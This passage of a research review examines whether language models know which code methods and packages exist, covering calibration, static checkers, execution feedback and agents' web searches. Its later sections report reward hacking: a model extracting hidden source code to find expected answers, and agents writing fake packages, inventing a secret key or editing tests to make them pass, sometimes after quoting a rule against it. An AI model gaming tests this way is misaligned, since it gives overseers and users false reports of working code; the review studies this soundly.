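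The gain on identifiers was small partly because the detector already had an AUROC of 0.971, meaning it put only 2.9% of pairs of right and wrong responses in the wrong order. Activations removed about 14% of Llama's remaining ranking errors on identifiers and about 17% on multiple choice, so by that measure they helped almost equally on both tasks.

The detector also had an advantage over the model because it learned from responses that the researchers had checked against the catalogue. The same identifier could appear in both its training and test data. For Qwen, the identifiers alone gave an AUROC of 0.983, which a detector can achieve by remembering which identifiers were wrong. Li and colleagues say that their data don't show how well detection would work on identifiers that the detector hadn't seen.

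A small gain from adding activations is also compatible with a model having a truth representation that affects its output. Suppose an internal state marked each identifier as real or invented and fully determined the probability the model gave it. Anyone who could see the probabilities would then learn nothing more from the state. A small gain is therefore what one would expect if a representation guides the output well, while a large gain would indicate information missing from the output. When Li and colleagues removed the token probabilities and the other signals obtained by generating the answers, activations added more. This fits the idea that the two sources overlap, but it doesn't show that the activations caused the probabilities.

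### Calibration

A model that can't tell whether a name is real could at least express the right amount of doubt. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. When such a model gave answers an 80% probability of being right, about 80% of them were right.

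They then had models answer open questions and judge the probability that their own answers were true. The results were encouraging, and better for larger models. Models also judged an answer better when they could first see several of their own attempts at the question. With further training, models could predict whether they would know an answer before giving any. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of question, though the predictions were less well calibrated. The predicted probability of knowing the answer also rose, as it should, when the researchers gave the model a text with relevant information.

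These findings may not apply to current assistants. GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning than before it, according to the OpenAI figures that Kalai and colleagues reproduced, and later models have had different and often more extensive post-training. A model's calibration on exam questions may also differ from its calibration on package names, which can sound right and still be unregistered.

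A model can also be well calibrated yet completely unable to spot its own inventions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented 4.1% of the packages it mentioned in Churilov's test. If it gave every package a 95.9% chance of existing, it would be perfectly calibrated on those mentions, but the probabilities wouldn't help anyone find the invented packages because they would be the same for real ones. A test on package names should therefore report both how well the probabilities match the outcomes and how well they separate invented names from real ones.

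Such a test can't use the probability of a name's tokens to measure the model's confidence that the package exists, because even a model that has learned which packages exist will vary its answer when several of them can do the job.

### How far the signals guide what a model writes

The experiments on known and unknown names come closest to showing that truth guides a model's output, because changing the features changed whether the model answered. But these features indicate whether a name is familiar, not whether a claim about it is true. A model that relied on them alone would decline to discuss a real but obscure package, and would describe a function that a famous library doesn't have.

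The code-error feature affects what Claude 3 Sonnet predicts a program will do, and GPT-4 Turbo's answers about package names depended on something correlated with whether the packages existed. Neither finding shows that information about errors or about whether a package exists affects which name a model chooses while writing a program. The weak results of self-refinement suggest that it often has little effect there, at least in small models.

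Part of the difficulty may be that a model writes a name piece by piece and can't delete what it has written. In `pip install huggingface-cli`, the name starts like that of a real package, huggingface_hub, and only becomes wrong at `-cli`. By the time the model can recognize the whole name as false, it can only add a correction afterwards. A model that first drafts its answer in separate reasoning can use its judgement to discard the name before the user sees it.

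Researchers could test whether a model invents package names because it lacks information or because it fails to use information it has. They could take invented names that the model reliably writes but rejects when asked about them, and strengthen the internal state behind the rejection while the model writes an install command. If the model switched to a real package that does the job, it had the information and had failed to use it. If it switched to another invented name, it could detect the mistake but had not learned the right answer. If it kept writing the same name, the state behind its answers about packages would have no detectable effect on which packages it recommends.

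## Whether checking against the world changes the answer

Many coding systems no longer rely on the model to recognize functions and packages it has invented, because they can run the code and show the model the result. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, describes such a system as a model that only reads and writes text and a harness, an ordinary program that runs the commands in that text and adds the results to what the model reads next. Together they form an agent, which repeats these steps until the model replies without a command.

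### One cycle

Suppose a user wants a program that finds the lines of a file containing the word "error", and the model makes the same mistake as Tom, the Java programmer:

1. The model writes `if line.contains("error"):` and a command to run the program.
2. The harness runs it. Python finds no such method and stops with the message `AttributeError: 'str' object has no attribute 'contains'`.
3. The harness adds this message to the conversation.
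4. The model, which now has both the code and the message as input, writes `if "error" in line:` instead.
5. The program runs, and the model replies that it has finished.

The error message shows only that `contains` is missing. The model draws the replacement from what it learned in training, so the cycle works less well for libraries it has never encountered. *Learning from Execution* (2026), which deals with companies' private libraries, reports that models still write many failing programs even when they have the documentation for every function they need. Error messages then give them more information about how to use the library.

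The correction also doesn't change the model's weights, so the model may write `contains` again in its next conversation, whereas Tom would probably remember the correction next week.

A sceptic can explain step 4 as more prediction, because programmers' forums contain many error messages followed by the right fix. The cycle makes the output more reliable, but it does not show what the model understands.

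### Willison's argument and its limits

*Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* (Willison, 2025) argues that invented references are the least harmful false things a model can write. Running the code exposes an invented method at once, and the programmer or the agent can correct it. A false sentence in an essay produces no error message, so a reader has to suspect it and look it up. Willison worries more about code that runs but does the wrong thing.

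If Willison is right, Churilov's rates of invention describe first drafts, and someone who uses an agent may see few of those errors. But an agent can only catch an invented method this way if someone runs the line that calls it. Python looks up a method only when it reaches the call, so an invented method in the part of a program that handles a full disk could go unnoticed for years. Willison also warns against trusting rarely used parts of a program that nobody has run.

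Running the code also can't reveal that a package is the wrong one if a package with that name exists. Lanyado's `huggingface-cli` was harmless, but *PackMonitor* (2026) points out that if such a package is malicious, the check itself may run the attacker's code inside the agent's environment.

Other packages exist but are poor choices. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) found known security flaws in 2.5% of the packages that coding agents added or updated, compared with 1.6% for people. The comparison is rough because the agents and people were doing different tasks. A package with a security flaw usually runs without errors.

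### Checking names without running the code

Static analysis tools examine code without running it. They can check parts of a program that a test run never reaches, and they don't execute a malicious package. Miranda-Pena and colleagues found that such tools caught between 14% and 85% of library hallucinations, depending on the tool, the model and the set of problems. For the 600 failures that they inspected by hand, they also recorded whether two standard tools, Mypy and Pyright, had flagged them for the right reason and whether static analysis could ever catch them:

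| Set of problems | Flagged by either tool | Flagged for the right reason | Possible in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| Odex | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

The estimated ceiling is therefore 48.5 to 77%. The 85% figure is higher only because tools sometimes flag a faulty program for the wrong reason. In Python, it is often hard to tell what kind of object a method belongs to. For example, the same operation on a data table may return one kind of object for a single column and another for two. Some failures in the sample came from unclear tasks or faulty tests, so the estimated ceiling doesn't cover invented names alone.

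Miranda-Pena and colleagues also asked OpenAI's o3-mini to repair the programs that had failed. On DS-1000, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran rose from 76.8% to 85.3%, but the share that passed the tests rose only from 47.7% to 49.3%. Most of the programs that newly ran still gave wrong results, which supports Willison's view that the greater danger is code that runs but is wrong.

Their measure can't establish their conclusion that inventions are hard to repair. It is the proportion of the remaining errors that involve an invention, which can stay the same while the number of inventions falls. For GPT-4 on DS-1000, even the proportion fell, from 8.1% to 1.9%.

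A checker does better when it has a complete list of what exists. *Hallucination Inspector* describes a tool that takes every class, method and constant from Android's official specification. For each call in a program, the tool identifies the object's class and checks whether that class has the method. In the audio case, this shows that the model called `setStreamType` on an object of the wrong class. The model's code also contained a constant, `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, that isn't in the specification.

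The researchers tested the tool on 51 updates of Android code by each of two open models, and compared it with GPT-5-mini, which judged the same code without the full specification:

| Checker | Model that wrote the code | Share of its flags that were right | Share of hallucinations it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of Android names | Qwen2.5 | 100% | 73% |
| List of Android names | Codestral | 100% | 90% |
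| GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5 | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-5-mini | Codestral | 50% | 56% |

The test is small, since only 47 of the updates contained a hallucination. But the result is plausible, because a list of Android's methods shows whether a method exists. Most of the errors the tool missed were calls with the wrong argument types or invented names that happened to match real ones.

Running the code can reveal problems that static checks miss. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) cites a test of Python projects that agents had prepared to run. A static check found no missing imports in 90% of the projects, but only 38% passed when the researchers imported the packages.

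### What happens when an agent looks a name up

An agent can also search for a name before using it. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether searching helps models name projects correctly on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. A project's address includes its owner's name, which users often leave out when they ask an assistant to download the project. The researchers first asked six models for the download command without a search tool. The models named the wrong owner 92.4% of the time for ten projects from 2025, and 0.9% of the time for five famous older ones.

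They then tested three models in Cursor CLI, a coding assistant that can search the web, on five recent projects. When the models searched first, 93.4% of the 939 addresses they gave were right, compared with 0.9% of the 442 they gave without searching. The models decided when to search, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. But the models could hardly ever supply these owners from memory, so searching must account for nearly all of the correct answers.

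Searching failed more often when projects had similar names. When researchers told Gemini 3 Flash to "clone" (download) a project called antigravity-manager, it searched every time but chose the wrong address in 55% of cases. The same problem could occur with packages if several seemed to fit the request.

Tools don't stop agents from making false assumptions. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 runs by coding agents and found at least one hallucinated tool call in 43.9% of them. A hallucinated tool call is a command that doesn't fit the agent's environment, which is a broader category than invented names. Such calls occurred in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of runs that solved the task, so agents can often succeed despite them.

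### Training on executed tests

Developers also run code during training. In the usual setup, as Gui describes it, they give the model a real software project from before someone fixed a bug, along with a description of the bug. They withhold tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The model makes several attempts, and an algorithm makes the steps in the successful ones more probable. Tasks that the model always solves or always fails teach it little, because all the attempts have the same result.

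Training a model on rewards from running its code ties its output to the library more directly than next-token prediction does. If a program calls a function that the installed version has removed, the program crashes and earns no reward, even if many tutorials use that function. If the library had kept the function, the same training could have rewarded the call. The model's output therefore comes to depend on which functions exist, as Nozick's conditions require, but only for the libraries and versions in the training environment.

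However, a model can pass a test without writing a correct program. It can delete the test, hard-code answers for the test's inputs, or end the program early with a signal of success. Training strengthens any of these that earns the reward, just as it would a correct solution. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

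Gui believes that models learn such shortcuts in training environments that leak the answers. That is plausible, but his evidence comes from finished models, so it doesn't show where they learned the behaviour.

Matter gave agents projects to set up, each of which needed a package they could not obtain, for example because it was on a company's private server. The tests could pass only if an agent wrote a fake package or changed the tests. When the agent SetupX used the model Qwen3.5-Plus without a rule against this, all 16 runs ended with passing tests. With such a rule in the prompt, 15 of 24 runs still did. In one of these, the model quoted the rule and wrote that it should report a failure, but then justified writing the package as "providing the missing dependency that the project requires".

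In another project, the agent lacked a secret key. It invented one and changed the expected result in the test to match.

These agents had correct information about the missing packages. In the runs Matter describes, they tried to install the package, failed, and wrote a fake because the install had failed. The fake made the import line work but didn't provide what the project needed, much like Lanyado's empty upload.

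One can defend the agents by pointing out that programmers also write stand-ins for services they can't reach, and that the agents had instructions to get the tests to pass. But when Matter asked a simpler agent only to report whether the tests passed, all 24 runs on impossible projects still ended with a fake. He then tried several remedies on that agent, with 16 runs for each model:

| Measure | Qwen3.5-Plus: runs that cheated | GPT-5.6 Luna: runs that cheated |
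|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| An instruction to stop and explain, and to write no replacement | 3 | 0 |
| The same instruction, with a reporting tool that ends the run | 0 | 0 |

The experiments cover two models and two impossible projects, and Matter didn't train the models. The experiments show that agents can aim to pass a test instead of achieving what the test measures, but they don't show that training on tests caused this.

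### The model or the model with its tools

An agent that runs its code can easily meet Nozick's third condition. If Python strings had no method named `startswith`, the program would crash and the agent would replace the call, so the name would not appear in the final version. The fourth condition is harder to meet. If the test machine has no internet connection, installing a real package fails, and the agent may abandon a correct name.

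It is less clear that the model itself is tracking the truth. *The End of Code Review* (2026) divides the work between a model that understands language and writes code, and tools that connect it to the state of the software. A short script could try a thousand likely method names and keep the first that doesn't crash. Its output would also depend on the facts, but nobody would think the script had a concept of truth. When Spira and colleagues' models looked up a recent project, they decided to search and chose among the results, but the owner's name came from the web.

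But people also rely on tools. Maya reads the documentation, her editor underlines unrecognized names, and Python reports the mistakes that remain. We still attribute the knowledge that a method exists to Maya alone. Nozick's test allows for this, since looking something up counts as a method of forming beliefs. If Maya's method can include the documentation, a model's can include Python's error messages.

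The best reply is that Maya understands what a check is for. She runs the program to find out whether the method exists, and she treats a run without errors as evidence that it does. If she discovered that the test file was empty, she would discard the result, while the script would keep it. A grasp of truth as a standard should make this difference, because it involves understanding that a passed test can be misleading.

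The reply doesn't show that models lack this understanding, because researchers can test whether a model treats a check as evidence. A model that does should check unprompted when it is unsure and skip the check when it has good reason to be confident. Spira and colleagues' results on unprompted searching are mixed. Without a search tool, Claude Opus 4.5 named the wrong owner every time for seven of the ten recent projects. In Cursor CLI, it searched in 73% of runs and named no wrong owner in the 155 runs that produced a usable address. The usable addresses it gave without searching were therefore also right, as one would expect if it searched when it didn't know.

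Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched less reliably when it needed to. When told to clone a project, it always searched for one called Archon but almost never for three others, even though it had named the wrong owner for all four every time when it had no search tool. For Gemini 3 Flash, the wording of the request mattered most. It searched in 99% of runs when told to "clone" a project and in 2% when told to "print a shell command to clone" it, though it had no more reason to be confident in the second case. It may have treated the second request as asking only for text, but the user would still need the right address.

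Which check a model chooses also matters. A successful `pip install` shows that a package with that name exists, but not that it is the right package. A model that understood this would also look at who publishes the package and what it does. Researchers could also give an agent a version of Python in which every import succeeds, even of a nonsense name. A careful programmer who noticed that no import ever failed would try a made-up name to see whether the check could fail.

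Matter's agents did badly on a simpler requirement, to not count a test as passed after rigging it. When the instructions ruled out writing a replacement package, GPT-5.6 Luna reported the problem in all 16 runs, so it could distinguish a fake package from the real one. Without that instruction or a similar rule, it wrote a fake package every time.
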